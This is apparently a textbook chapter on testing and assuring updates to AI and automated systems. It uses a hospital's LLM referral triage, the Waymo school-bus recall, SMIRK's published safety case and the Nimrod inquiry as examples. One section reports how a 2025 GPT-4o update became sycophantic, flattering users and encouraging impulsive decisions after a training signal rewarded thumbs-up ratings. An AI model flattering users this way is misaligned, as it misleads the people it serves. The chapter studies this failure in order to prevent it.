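The new version of the LLM fixes 40 mistakes and makes 30 new ones. In ordinary software, those 30 regressions would block the release. Almost every change to an LLM breaks something, so a team that followed that rule could never update the model. But if the team just picks the version with the higher average score, it deploys all 30 regressions without having looked at them.

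The 930 letters on which both versions were right or both were wrong don't help to show which is better. *McNemar's test* therefore uses only the other 70. If the versions are equally good, each of these letters is as likely to be a fix as a regression, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is:

(fixed − broken)² ÷ (fixed + broken) = (40 − 30)² ÷ (40 + 30) = 1.43

Two equally good versions would give a test statistic of 1.43 or more about 23 percent of the time (*p* ≈ 0.23), so the team hasn't shown an improvement. It hasn't shown that the versions are equal either, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.6 percentage points to a gain of 2.6.

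The change also leaves 3 percent of letters newly miscoded, which is 60 a week at the hospital. In a test of 2,700 letters with the same proportions, the improvement would be statistically significant, but the hospital would still have 60 newly miscoded letters a week. The new errors may also be harder to catch than the ones they replace. If the nurse has learned to distrust the LLM's codes for scanned letters, she or he is more likely to miss a mistake on a typed one.

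Some of the 70 differences may not come from the update, because the LLM can give different codes for the same letter from run to run. The team can measure this variation by running the old version twice. If 10 letters go from right to wrong between those two runs, about 10 of the 30 regressions may be noise.

### Sorting the differences by harm

The team should next sort the 70 letters by the kind of error. The result might look like this:

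| Error | Fixed | Newly made |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent letter given a lower code | 0 | 2 |
| Routine letter coded as urgent | 26 | 9 |
| Any other wrong code | 14 | 19 |

All of the net gain comes from fewer false urgent codes, while the most dangerous error has become more common. McNemar's test cannot detect a change in the first row, because with only two letters it gives *p* = 0.5 even when both change for the worse. The limit in the consultant's requirement is more informative. About 30 of the 1,000 letters are urgent, and a version that missed 0.8 percent of urgent letters would miss two or more out of 30 only about 2.4 percent of the time. The new version therefore probably exceeds the limit, even though its average went up.

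Thirty urgent letters are too few for a release decision. The team should run both versions on a larger set of urgent letters that were not used to select either one. This rules out the urgent letters from the original release test, because the old version passed that test without a miss. The new version can only match it or do worse on those letters, so even a slightly better version could look worse.

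The consultant should decide which trade-offs are acceptable before the comparison. Otherwise, after seeing the results, someone will argue that 17 fewer false alarms are worth two missed patients.

### What the change affects

Besides the comparison, checking a change involves *impact analysis*, which means working out which requirements and existing evidence the change affects. The size of an edit does not reliably predict how much it will affect.

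| Change | Evidence the team has to renew |
|---|---|
| Clearer wording in an error message | Ordinary software tests |
| New library for reading PDF files | Interface tests, and a comparison on scanned and long letters |
| One sentence in the prompt | The full comparison, including letters the LLM should decline |
| New LLM version | All of the above, and the nurse's catch rate |
| New triage guideline | The codes of the test letters, then the full comparison |
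| Retrained camera network | Misses in every operating condition, and joint misses with the radar |

Changing the LLM can change the nurse's catch rate, which is easy to forget because the nurse hasn't changed. The team measured that rate on letters the old LLM got wrong, and the new one gets different letters wrong. If the nurse catches fewer of these, the two together miss more patients, even if the LLM's miss rate stays the same. The carmaker has the same problem with the radar. A new network that misses fewer pedestrians overall could still miss more of those the radar also misses.

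### Shadow running, staged rollout and rollback

A new version that passes the comparison can run in *shadow*, like the first LLM before its release, while the old version's codes still determine the appointments. At the rates above, exactly one version would be right on about 140 letters a week, and clinicians could read those in under five hours. They would learn which version is better on current letters, but not how often both are wrong, so they should also read a random sample of the letters on which the two agree.

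Shadow running works less well for the car. If the old network makes the car brake, the shadow run can't show what would have happened without braking. Engineers can record where the two networks disagree, but they need simulation or a test track to find out how the car would have behaved with the new network in control.

In a *staged rollout*, the new version goes live for a small share of cases first, as Cloudflare now does with its configuration files. This limits the damage, but a short first stage can't reliably detect rare errors. If the hospital gives the new version 5 percent of its letters, that is 100 a week, of which 3 are urgent. If the version missed 4 percent of urgent letters, the first miss would take about eight weeks to appear on average. A first week without problems is therefore almost no evidence about missed patients, though it is good evidence that the software doesn't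 crash.

*Rollback* means returning to the previous version. It works only if that version still exists, is still compatible with the software around it, and somebody has practised switching to it. The survey *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou, 2026) notes that the most advanced cars can have more than 100 control units, and that updates and compatibility between them are hard to manage. If the carmaker restores the old network but leaves the new braking code in place, the two may never have run together. Similarly, if the hospital restores its old prompt, it may bring back a guideline that clinicians have since replaced.

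Rollback also doesn't correct the errors the bad version has already made. If the hospital withdraws a version after it has coded 4,000 letters in two weeks, the team can use the log to find those letters, run the old version on them, and have clinicians first read the ones the two versions coded differently.

### Changes the hospital doesn't make

A vendor can change the LLM without asking the hospital. The usual defence is *version pinning*, which means calling a dated version of the model instead of a name that always points to the newest one. The hospital should do this, since it turns many surprise changes into planned ones. But pinning keeps only the model the same. Anthropic's three bugs in 2025 were in the software and hardware settings used to serve its models, so a customer with a pinned version could still have received worse replies.

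A pinned version is also available only until its vendor retires it. After that, the hospital cannot roll back to it, and the nurse's queue is the only fallback. It would be wise to keep possible successors under test at all times, preferably including one from another vendor, and to budget for a full comparison every year.

Changing a model can break the software that uses it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the June version wrapped its code in extra formatting marks. Software that ran the programs directly would have stopped working, even though the programs themselves weren't necessarily worse.

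The same study first reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 98 to 2 percent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the test had measured a change in the model's usual answer rather than a loss of ability. A hospital that compared versions only on urgent letters could mistake a similar change for an improvement and choose a version that codes everything as urgent.

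*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) studied prompts for detecting toxic comments and found that a model update could reduce a prompt's accuracy and change which prompt was best. Since a single wrong answer from an LLM isn't necessarily a bug, the paper proposes that regression tests track groups of similar inputs instead of individual ones. The hospital's tests would then raise an alarm if the LLM got worse on scanned eye referrals, even if it got better on everything else.

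### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce this behaviour. The next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

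OpenAI described its release process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May. Automated evaluations of mathematics, coding and general helpfulness looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in small trials that compared it with the old one on live traffic. The process also included safety evaluations and hands-on checks by experienced staff, some of whom said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It released the model because of the good evaluation results and the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

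The live trial's main measure rewarded this fault, because people tend to like flattery. A hospital could make a similar mistake by asking booking staff which LLM version they prefer, since they might favour one that sends fewer letters to the nurse.

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A team that tests changes separately therefore still has to test them together.

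### Approving changes in advance

A regulator that reviews every retraining can become a bottleneck, and a company may leave a known weakness in service because the paperwork for fixing it takes too long. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, offers *predetermined change control plans* to avoid this. Congress authorized these plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later.

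The manufacturer submits the plan together with the device. It has three parts:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining on images from a new scanner
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way the update reaches users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes affect one another

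If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. The normal rules apply to changes outside the plan.

UN Regulation 156 governs software updates to vehicles. It applies in the European Union and other countries that have adopted it, and has covered all new cars sold in the EU since July 2024. An approval authority first examines the carmaker's system for managing software updates and issues a certificate that lasts three years. For each update, the carmaker must then record which vehicles it is for, whether it is compatible with their other software, and whether it affects any function that the authority has approved. If an update affects an approved function, the carmaker must go back to the authority before releasing it. An identification number links the approved functions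 to their software versions.

The FDA can approve specific future changes, while under Regulation 156 regulators approve the update process and important changes must go back for review. Retraining the carmaker's pedestrian network would probably count as an important change, because emergency braking has its own UN approval tests. But those tests use a few standard scenes with a dummy, so the retrained network could pass them even if it had become worse at detecting people in dark coats. Regulation 156 also requires that a car return to its earlier software or a safe state when an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway. This requirement doesn't cover a worse network that installs correctly.

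The best argument for approving changes in advance is that the manufacturer must write down its pass criteria before it sees the results. Advance approval also lets the regulator examine the method carefully once instead of skimming twenty similar submissions, and it can make devices safer by giving small fixes a faster route.

However, regressions are by nature unplanned. A manufacturer can promise in its plan that accuracy won't fall, and the update with 40 fixes and 30 regressions would appear to keep that promise. Small losses can also accumulate. If each update is allowed to lose half a point against the previous version, six updates can lose three points without any of them failing. Manufacturers can prevent this by comparing every update with the version the regulator originally approved, and by replacing test cases that they have used too often.

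Advance approval seems reasonable for narrow changes, such as retraining the same network on more data of a known kind, if each kind of harm has its own pass mark. It's much harder to justify for a rented LLM, because a company that sold the referral system doesn't know what the vendor will change, and so could hardly describe the vendor's next model in a plan.

### Waymo and the school buses

The United States doesn't apply Regulation 156. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, can investigate and seek a recall afterwards. Waymo's driverless taxis have tested how well this system works when a fix may have been inadequate.

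American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an evaluation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency noted that Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar earlier incidents were very likely.

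Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) shows that this behaviour was a regression. The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and it had not caused the behaviour before. A software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions as input, the unchanged feature sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved on.

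Although prediction of this kind is often learned, the report doesn't say whether the changed part was, so the recall isn't evidence about neural networks in particular. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, expects end-to-end learning to struggle with rare situations that have their own rules, but he doesn't claim that this caused the incidents.

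Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and the company rolled it out in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritised getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

It filed the recall, for 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December, more than three weeks after the last car had received the software. The recall therefore formally recorded the November fix and was not a second attempt, although Koopman counts two failed fixes and the Austin school district also listed the update and the recall separately.

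#### Incidents after the fix

The Austin district had become the main source of evidence because, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, all 519 of its buses carry cameras that record passing cars. In its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that software updates were in place. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road.

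Those five show that Waymo gave its assurance too early. They don't prove that the new software failed, because the rollout lasted until 17 November and some of the cars may still have had the old version. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at school-run times. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined, saying it believed the fixes were sufficient.

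In early December, Waymo brought two cars to a district parking lot for four hours of tests with seven buses. Two or three more violations followed. By mid-January, the total was 24, so the district had recorded five in about eight weeks, or six school weeks excluding the winter holidays. The old rate would have produced nine in six school weeks. Even if the rate hadn't changed, there was about a 12 percent chance of five or fewer violations, so the rate may have fallen, but these numbers don't establish that it did.

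#### What the remote agent answered

One of the January incidents had, at least in part, a different cause from the one in the recall report. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on the morning of 12 January while other drivers went past. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent in Michigan. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers.

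School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) has an overstated headline, because the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The agent gave a wrong answer, but Waymo also designed the system so that one wrong answer was enough to move the car. A software fix that makes the car stop and ask can therefore work as intended and still lead to a violation if the answer is wrong.

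If, for example, a car asked for help at one stopped bus in 20 and agents answered wrongly 2 percent of the time, agents' errors alone would cause it to pass one stopped bus in 1,000, however good its own software was. The test of the fix should therefore include the remote agents, just as the hospital's test should include the nurse. The single incident shows that an agent's error can cause a car to pass a stopped bus, but not how many of the other incidents happened this way.

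#### Recall query RQ26006

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) adds that all the vehicles use the company's fifth-generation driving system.

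A query can lead to a demand for another recall, but it isn't a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March" (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), the statement referred to school-bus citations.

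Both sides' figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Most incidents came after the fix, but the fix may still have helped, because the period before it was only about two months. Suppose Waymo's cars passed 50 of the 10,000 stopped buses they met before the fix and 60 of the 40,000 they met afterwards. Most of the incidents would have come after the fix, yet the rate would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.15 percent. The real totals are confidential, as Bot Mutiny notes, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rates.

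Waymo's count has a different weakness, because a citation requires someone to see the car and report it, and few places have Austin's cameras. Waymo says the first known incident led to no citation. Still, at the 2025 rate, Austin would have recorded about 30 violations in 20 school weeks. If its cameras have recorded none since March, and the cars still meet as many buses, something has improved a great deal. That would count in favour of Waymo's current software, but not necessarily of the November 2025 fix, since violations continued for weeks after it.

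### What would show that the fix worked

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter sent to Waymo during the first evaluation, asks for most of the evidence an assessor would need to check the fix. It requests the number of stopped school buses each car has encountered, the exact software version at each incident, the role of remote staff, and every related test and change.

| Evidence | Mistake it guards against |
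|---|---|
| Violations per stopped bus, for each software version | Reading a change in traffic, or in the number of cars, as a change in safety |
| Recorded incidents replayed in simulation with the old and new software | Crediting the fix with an improvement that has another cause |
| The cause of each later incident | Treating a remote agent's error as the old fault, or the old fault as a new one |
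| Bus camera footage matched with the cars' own logs | Counting only the violations that somebody reported |
| Tests with fire engines, ambulances and public buses | Missing a regression caused by the fix itself |

The last row follows from how Waymo repaired the fault. Its engineers limited a feature meant to keep cars from blocking other vehicles, so they also need to show that a car waiting for a school bus doesn't now trap an ambulance behind it.

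The replay should reproduce the fault before anyone trusts it to confirm the repair. If the old software passed a bus on the road but stays stopped for it in the simulator, the simulation lacks whatever caused the mistake, and a good result for the new software is weak evidence that the repair works. The four hours of parking lot tests had a similar problem, because a car can behave well in front of a parked bus and still misjudge one in traffic when other drivers are passing it.

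By the rule of three from release testing, an assessor would also need about 6,000 encounters without a violation to show that cars pass fewer than one stopped bus in 2,000. Waymo's fleet might collect that many quickly, but only encounters since the last relevant change count.

Waymo accounts for a tiny share of the little over 7,000 illegal passes that Austin's cameras record each year, but also for a tiny share of the city's cars. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at stopping for buses, whereas the company has said that they were better. Neither claim can be checked without knowing how many stopped buses each group met.

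Koopman also asks when a company should stop operating while it looks for a fix. Waymo could have kept its cars away from school buses at certain hours, or put safety drivers in them, until it had evidence that the new software worked. For the LLM, the hospital's breach limit already determines when to stop.

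## Writing the safety case and having it assessed

By the time the hospital wants to release its referral system, it has test results, an interface contract, a figure for the nurse's catch rate and a record of the booking manager trying the switch. The safety case combines these into one argument that the system is acceptably safe, because none of them shows this alone. An outsider can then follow the argument and challenge it.

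### The parts of the argument

A *claim* is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the LLM misses at most 0.8 percent of urgent letters". *Evidence* is a record that somebody can check, such as the results of the release test. The *argument* is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim, and an *assumption* is something the argument relies on but doesn't prove. A *defeater* is a reason a step in the argument might fail even if the evidence is genuine.

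Suppose the LLM handles 373 urgent letters without a miss. The calculation from the release test then gives the 0.8 percent claim, assuming that future letters will resemble the test letters. If one family practice wrote half of the test letters, that is a defeater, because the results are still accurate but no longer support the claim.

Authors often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The main claim has to be narrow enough to test. For example, the hospital can argue that, among typed letters in English about adult patients, at most 12 urgent ones a year get past every check. "The LLM is safe" is too broad to argue for.

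### What each stage of AMLAS hands to the next

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's six-stage method for building a safety case for a learned component. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a standard argument pattern with its own evidence.

| Stage | What the team starts with | What it hands on |
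|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system, and descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | The safety requirements the component has to meet |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable targets for performance and robustness |
| 3. Data | The targets | Development and internal test data for stage 4, and verification data for stage 5 |
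| 4. Learning | The targets, development data and internal test data | A trained model, with a log of the choices behind it |
| 5. Verification | The targets, the model and the verification data | Independent test results or proofs |
| 6. Deployment | The model, the system's safety requirements and realistic scenarios | Integration test results, and a log of the mistakes the system has to tolerate |

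For the carmaker, stage 1 might require the camera to mark pedestrians early enough for the car to brake. In stage 2, the team turns that into a permitted miss rate under street lighting, whatever pedestrians wear, and in stage 3 into a requirement for night images of people in dark coats. If the network still misses people in dark coats in stage 5, the team goes back to the data, or even to the requirements. As with the hospital's release test, the developers must not see the verification images.

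AMLAS takes the requirements for the whole system as given and records this as an assumption. If the carmaker has misjudged how early the brakes need a detection, even a flawless AMLAS case will support the wrong requirement. The safety case for the whole car must therefore justify that figure separately.

The method is also mainly for models that finish training on labelled data before release. The hospital rents its LLM, so the vendor holds the training data and training records. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to systems that learn by trial and error, where there is a similar mismatch. It replaces the three data sets with plans for training, internal testing and verification, and keeps the six stages. The hospital could adapt AMLAS too, by replacing the training records with the letters used to develop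 the prompt and a log of every prompt and LLM version it tried. These would reveal much less about why the LLM behaves as it does, so the argument would have to rest mostly on the last two stages.

### What UL 4600 and Assurance 2.0 add

UL 4600, which the certifier UL first published in 2020, is a standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists topics and known pitfalls that the case has to address, and it requires an independent assessment and safety performance indicators. It does not set an accident rate or a number of test miles. Driver assistance is outside its main scope, but a carmaker selling it could still use the lists to check for hazards it has overlooked.

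Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, concerns the reasoning itself. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, describe its five permitted kinds of step. The hospital's case could use all of them:

- *Concretion* makes a vague claim specific. "Acceptably safe" becomes "at most 12 urgent letters a year get past every check".
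- *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts, here the LLM's miss rate, the nurse's catch rate and the behaviour of the old software.
- *Substitution* swaps one claim for another, such as the miss rate on this spring's letters for the miss rate on next year's.
- *Calculation* combines numbers. With 3,120 urgent letters a year, 3,120 × 0.008 × 0.5 is about 12.
- *Evidence incorporation* connects a claim to a record, such as the release test.

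Each step may need a *side claim* to justify it. The substitution above is valid only if the letters don't change much between spring and next year, and stating this assumption gives a reviewer something specific to dispute. Authors also have to record defeaters and either refute them or openly accept them as remaining risk.

Chen and colleagues, who include an engineer at the self-driving company Wayve, argue that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to check that a case covers everything, and that measuring confidence and handling defeaters in practice remain unsolved problems. They also criticise AMLAS for relying on manual work and focusing more on development than on what happens after release. They propose templates that divide the case by development phase and then by people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and environment. Such templates make it harder to leave out a topic,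 but they can't show whether the argument under each heading is any good.

### SMIRK, a published case for pedestrian braking

Companies seldom publish their safety cases. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. It covers the learned component of SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system they built to run in a driving simulator. SMIRK closely resembles the carmaker's system. A radar tracks objects ahead, and when one is less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. The car brakes only if the network finds one and two further checks pass.

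One of those checks is an out-of-distribution detector. A second network, an *autoencoder*, compresses the part of the image around the supposed pedestrian and then rebuilds it. The rebuilt image is less accurate when the original is unlike those the network was trained on, so the software rejects the detection if the error is too large. The other check applies simple rules, such as that pedestrians must be on the ground.

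The team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't one. It then restricted the operating domain to rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The main targets were to find at least 93 percent of pedestrians within 80 metres, to miss no more than 7 percent within 50 metres, and to produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres.

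The simulator supplied all the data. The team used eight human figures and five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes, and kept different figures for training, internal testing and verification. Engineers from a different company ran the verification on 208,884 images, but these show only three people: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker.

On its own, the pedestrian network produced too many false detections to meet its target. The out-of-distribution detector solved that problem at a price:

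| Within 80 metres | Network alone | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the component with the detector meets every requirement. Their own tables give reason to doubt two of those results.

The first concerns runs of misses. The written requirement is that in 99 percent of five-image sequences, the component misses a pedestrian in no more than one image. The results table allows 3 percent of sequences to fail instead of 1 percent. With the detector on, 2.3 percent failed, so the component meets the table's limit but not the written requirement.

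The other problem is that the component misses one kind of pedestrian too often. Borg and colleagues treat children as the most troublesome group and show that the component meets its targets for them. But of the 2,762 pedestrian images that the detector wrongly rejected, all within 50 metres, 2,546 showed the construction worker, 203 the child and 13 the woman. The three figures followed the same routes, so roughly 29,000 of the images within that distance show the worker. The component missed about 9 percent of these, which is above the 7 percent limit, but this can't be seen from the overall miss rate of 3.2 percent. The most likely explanation is that the worker's clothes looked unlike anything in the training images.

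The effect could be worse in a moving car, because once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it. The team tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. It braked in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car barely slowed. Only four scenarios involved the worker, plus four repeats with slightly different speeds and positions, and the car braked each time. If SMIRK ignored one worker in ten, there would still be a 43 percent chance of the car braking in all eight runs.

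Borg and colleagues acknowledge the limits of simulation. A simulated scene contains only what somebody puts in it, so the tests for false braking used cones and pyramids but no dogs, road signs or blowing plastic bags. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature. The team hasn't systematically worked out how the safety case would transfer to a real vehicle, and it warns that nobody should ever use SMIRK in one. Industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project removed most records of who had contributed what, and the team accepts that this threatens the validity of its work.

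SMIRK is still the most useful example here, because outsiders can find these problems only when a safety case's figures are published. It also shows how much work a small claim takes. The team needed all 34 documents and data sets prescribed by AMLAS to support a claim about one pedestrian on an empty road.

### A short case for the referral system

The hospital's main claim is that at most 12 urgent letters a year get past every check. It applies to one LLM version, one prompt and the stated kinds of letter. Three smaller claims support it:

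| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The LLM misses at most 0.8% of urgent letters | No misses among 373 urgent letters | The test letters resemble those in service |
| The nurse catches at least half of the LLM's misses | The nurse found 15 of 20 planted letters | The nurse will go on reading as carefully |
| The old software never books an appointment from a missing, invalid or uncorrected code | All stub tests passed for the four known programs that read the code | No other program reads it |

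Finding 15 of the planted letters is enough to support the second claim, because a nurse who catches only half of such letters on average would find 15 or more about 2 percent of the time. The main claim then follows from the calculation above.

The hospital could have based its limit on its staff's performance instead. Hawkins and colleagues describe a retinal referral classifier that rated urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one specialist did so 20 times on the same cases. Such a comparison is easy to explain to patients. But specialists differ, so the choice of specialist could decide whether the model passes.

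#### Unrepresentative test letters

Suppose the team tested only letters that staff had marked urgent, so the test left out the vaguely worded urgent letters that staff overlooked. If these make up 5 percent of all urgent letters, and the LLM misses 20 percent of them and 0.5 percent of the rest, its real miss rate is about 1.5 percent. If the nurse catches half of the misses, as claimed, 23 urgent letters a year get through. To keep that number at 12, the nurse would have to catch almost three-quarters of them.

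The easiest way to find such letters is to start with last year's "routine" patients who turned out to need urgent care. Clinics already know who they are, and clinicians can recode their letters using only what the referrer wrote. If the LLM does badly on these letters, the first claim fails. If the hospital can find only a dozen, the defeater stays open, and the safety case should state that doubt alongside the main claim.

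#### Reviewers who trust the model

The nurse caught 15 out of 20 mistakes in the weeks before release, when everyone was looking for them. After a year of mostly correct codes, the nurse may catch fewer. If the catch rate falls to 20 percent, the nurse will miss about 20 urgent letters a year, even if the LLM has not changed.

The same trust can bias the test, because clinicians who see the LLM's code before choosing their own may agree with it in borderline cases, which makes a miss look like a correct answer. The hospital can prevent this by hiding the LLM's code from them. The second claim needs an expiry date because the hospital can't guarantee that the nurse will stay attentive. The hospital can renew that claim using the quarterly planted letters, provided the nurse doesn't know when they are coming.

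#### An unlisted consumer of the urgency code

In winter, when waiting lists are long, an old program copies the urgency codes every night and sends some routine patients to a private clinic. The records team logged access to the urgency code field in spring, so they never saw the program.

The nurse checks each letter the day after the LLM codes it, so this program acts before the nurse does. If it takes a fifth of the letters with low codes, then of the 25 urgent letters that the LLM misses in a year, 5 leave the hospital before the nurse sees them. The nurse catches half of the other 20, so 15 are missed in total, even though both the LLM and the nurse perform exactly as claimed.

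Adding the program to the list would fix this fault, but the list could still be incomplete because there may be a sixth program. A better fix is to keep each new code in a separate field and copy it to the old one only after the nurse's check. The third claim then no longer depends on a complete list. This adds a day's delay, so codes of 1 should skip the wait.

### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

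The hospital's staff wrote their safety case to show that the system is acceptable, and people who set out to show something tend to notice evidence for it more than evidence against it. The best-known warning is the loss of an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. A safety case from 2004–05 had concluded that the aircraft was safe, but leaking fuel met a hot pipe and the fire killed all 14 people on board.

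*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists the faults of military safety cases. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009), describes long documents that outside consultants wrote without involving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. The consultants argued that a platform was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. Most engineers at the Nimrod's home base didn't know that its safety case existed.

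Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces the inquiry's summary, reports that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40 percent of the hazards in the Nimrod safety case "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", including the fire hazard near the hot pipe. A reader could have found grounds to refuse the case just by counting the open hazards. People had assumed for decades that the aircraft was safe, and they treated the case as paperwork.

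*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) makes a general criticism of safety cases. In *NYTimes*, a 2014 discussion among safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's concern: a regulator who reads a persuasive case starts to think like the people who wrote it and stops acting as an opponent. Ladkin (2014) asked in the same discussion why, if this bias is such a problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from it. Another engineer agreed that the bias exists but saw it in every kind of regulation, and had found a safety case useful for keeping track of hazards on a three-year rail project with 50 staff.

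Wilkinson, reviewing Leveson's paper, rejected the suggestion that companies favour safety cases because they are easy, on the grounds that the rules made companies take much more responsibility for managing their own risks. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins dismiss some objections, such as that teams write safety cases only at the end of development, but accept confirmation bias as a credible risk. Habli and Hawkins also helped write AMLAS, so they have no obvious motive to concede this. All three add that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they work.

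Ladkin's question is a fair challenge, but it doesn't show that safety cases avoid the problem. The practical issue is which countermeasures work, and each of the usual three has a weakness.

Independent assessors have no reason to defend the design, but their independence helps only if they have the skill and time to examine the substance of the safety case. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, and it still failed. Haddon-Cave complains that auditors checked whether a team had followed the process and not whether the argument was right.

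Authors who list defeaters have to write down what could go wrong, but they may choose objections they can answer. SMIRK's team looked for a group with weak results and examined children, but its tables contained a worse result for the construction worker. An assessor should therefore write a separate list of defeaters before reading the authors' list.

Evidence from service is the hardest to dismiss. If the nurse finds four missed letters in a month, the LLM's claimed miss rate will look poorly supported, whatever the diagram shows. But this evidence arrives only after release, when patients are already exposed to the risk, so it can't replace the other two kinds of evidence.

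### Checking the reviewers

Since so little is known about how well reviews work, a hospital should test its own. It can plant flaws in a copy of the case, much as it plants letters for the nurse. It could change the stated number of test letters from 373 to 273 without changing the conclusion, or give the wrong prompt version for one set of results. An assessor who finds only one of five planted flaws has probably missed real ones too.

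Comparing reviewers' findings also helps, because the overlap gives an estimate of how many flaws remain. The SMIRK project did this for its requirements and data specifications, which reviewers inspected separately before they met. The simplest way to estimate the total is to multiply the two reviewers' counts and divide by the number of flaws that both found. If one reviewer finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, so a clinician and a programmer make a better pair than two programmers.

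### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor needs the underlying records as well as the case, and the authority to delay the release.

| Ask for | Stop the release if |
|---|---|
| The exact versions of the model, prompt and surrounding code behind each result | The team tested a different combination from the one it will release |
| Results for each important group, with every check switched on | A group exceeds its limit, or the results use a looser limit than the requirement |
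| How the team chose the test cases and who set the right answers | Developers tuned the system on those cases, or the answers came from the model |
| Every program that can act on the output, and the fault-injection results | A program can act on an invalid output, or before a check that the case relies on |
| Measurements of every human check | The main claim depends on a catch rate that nobody has measured |
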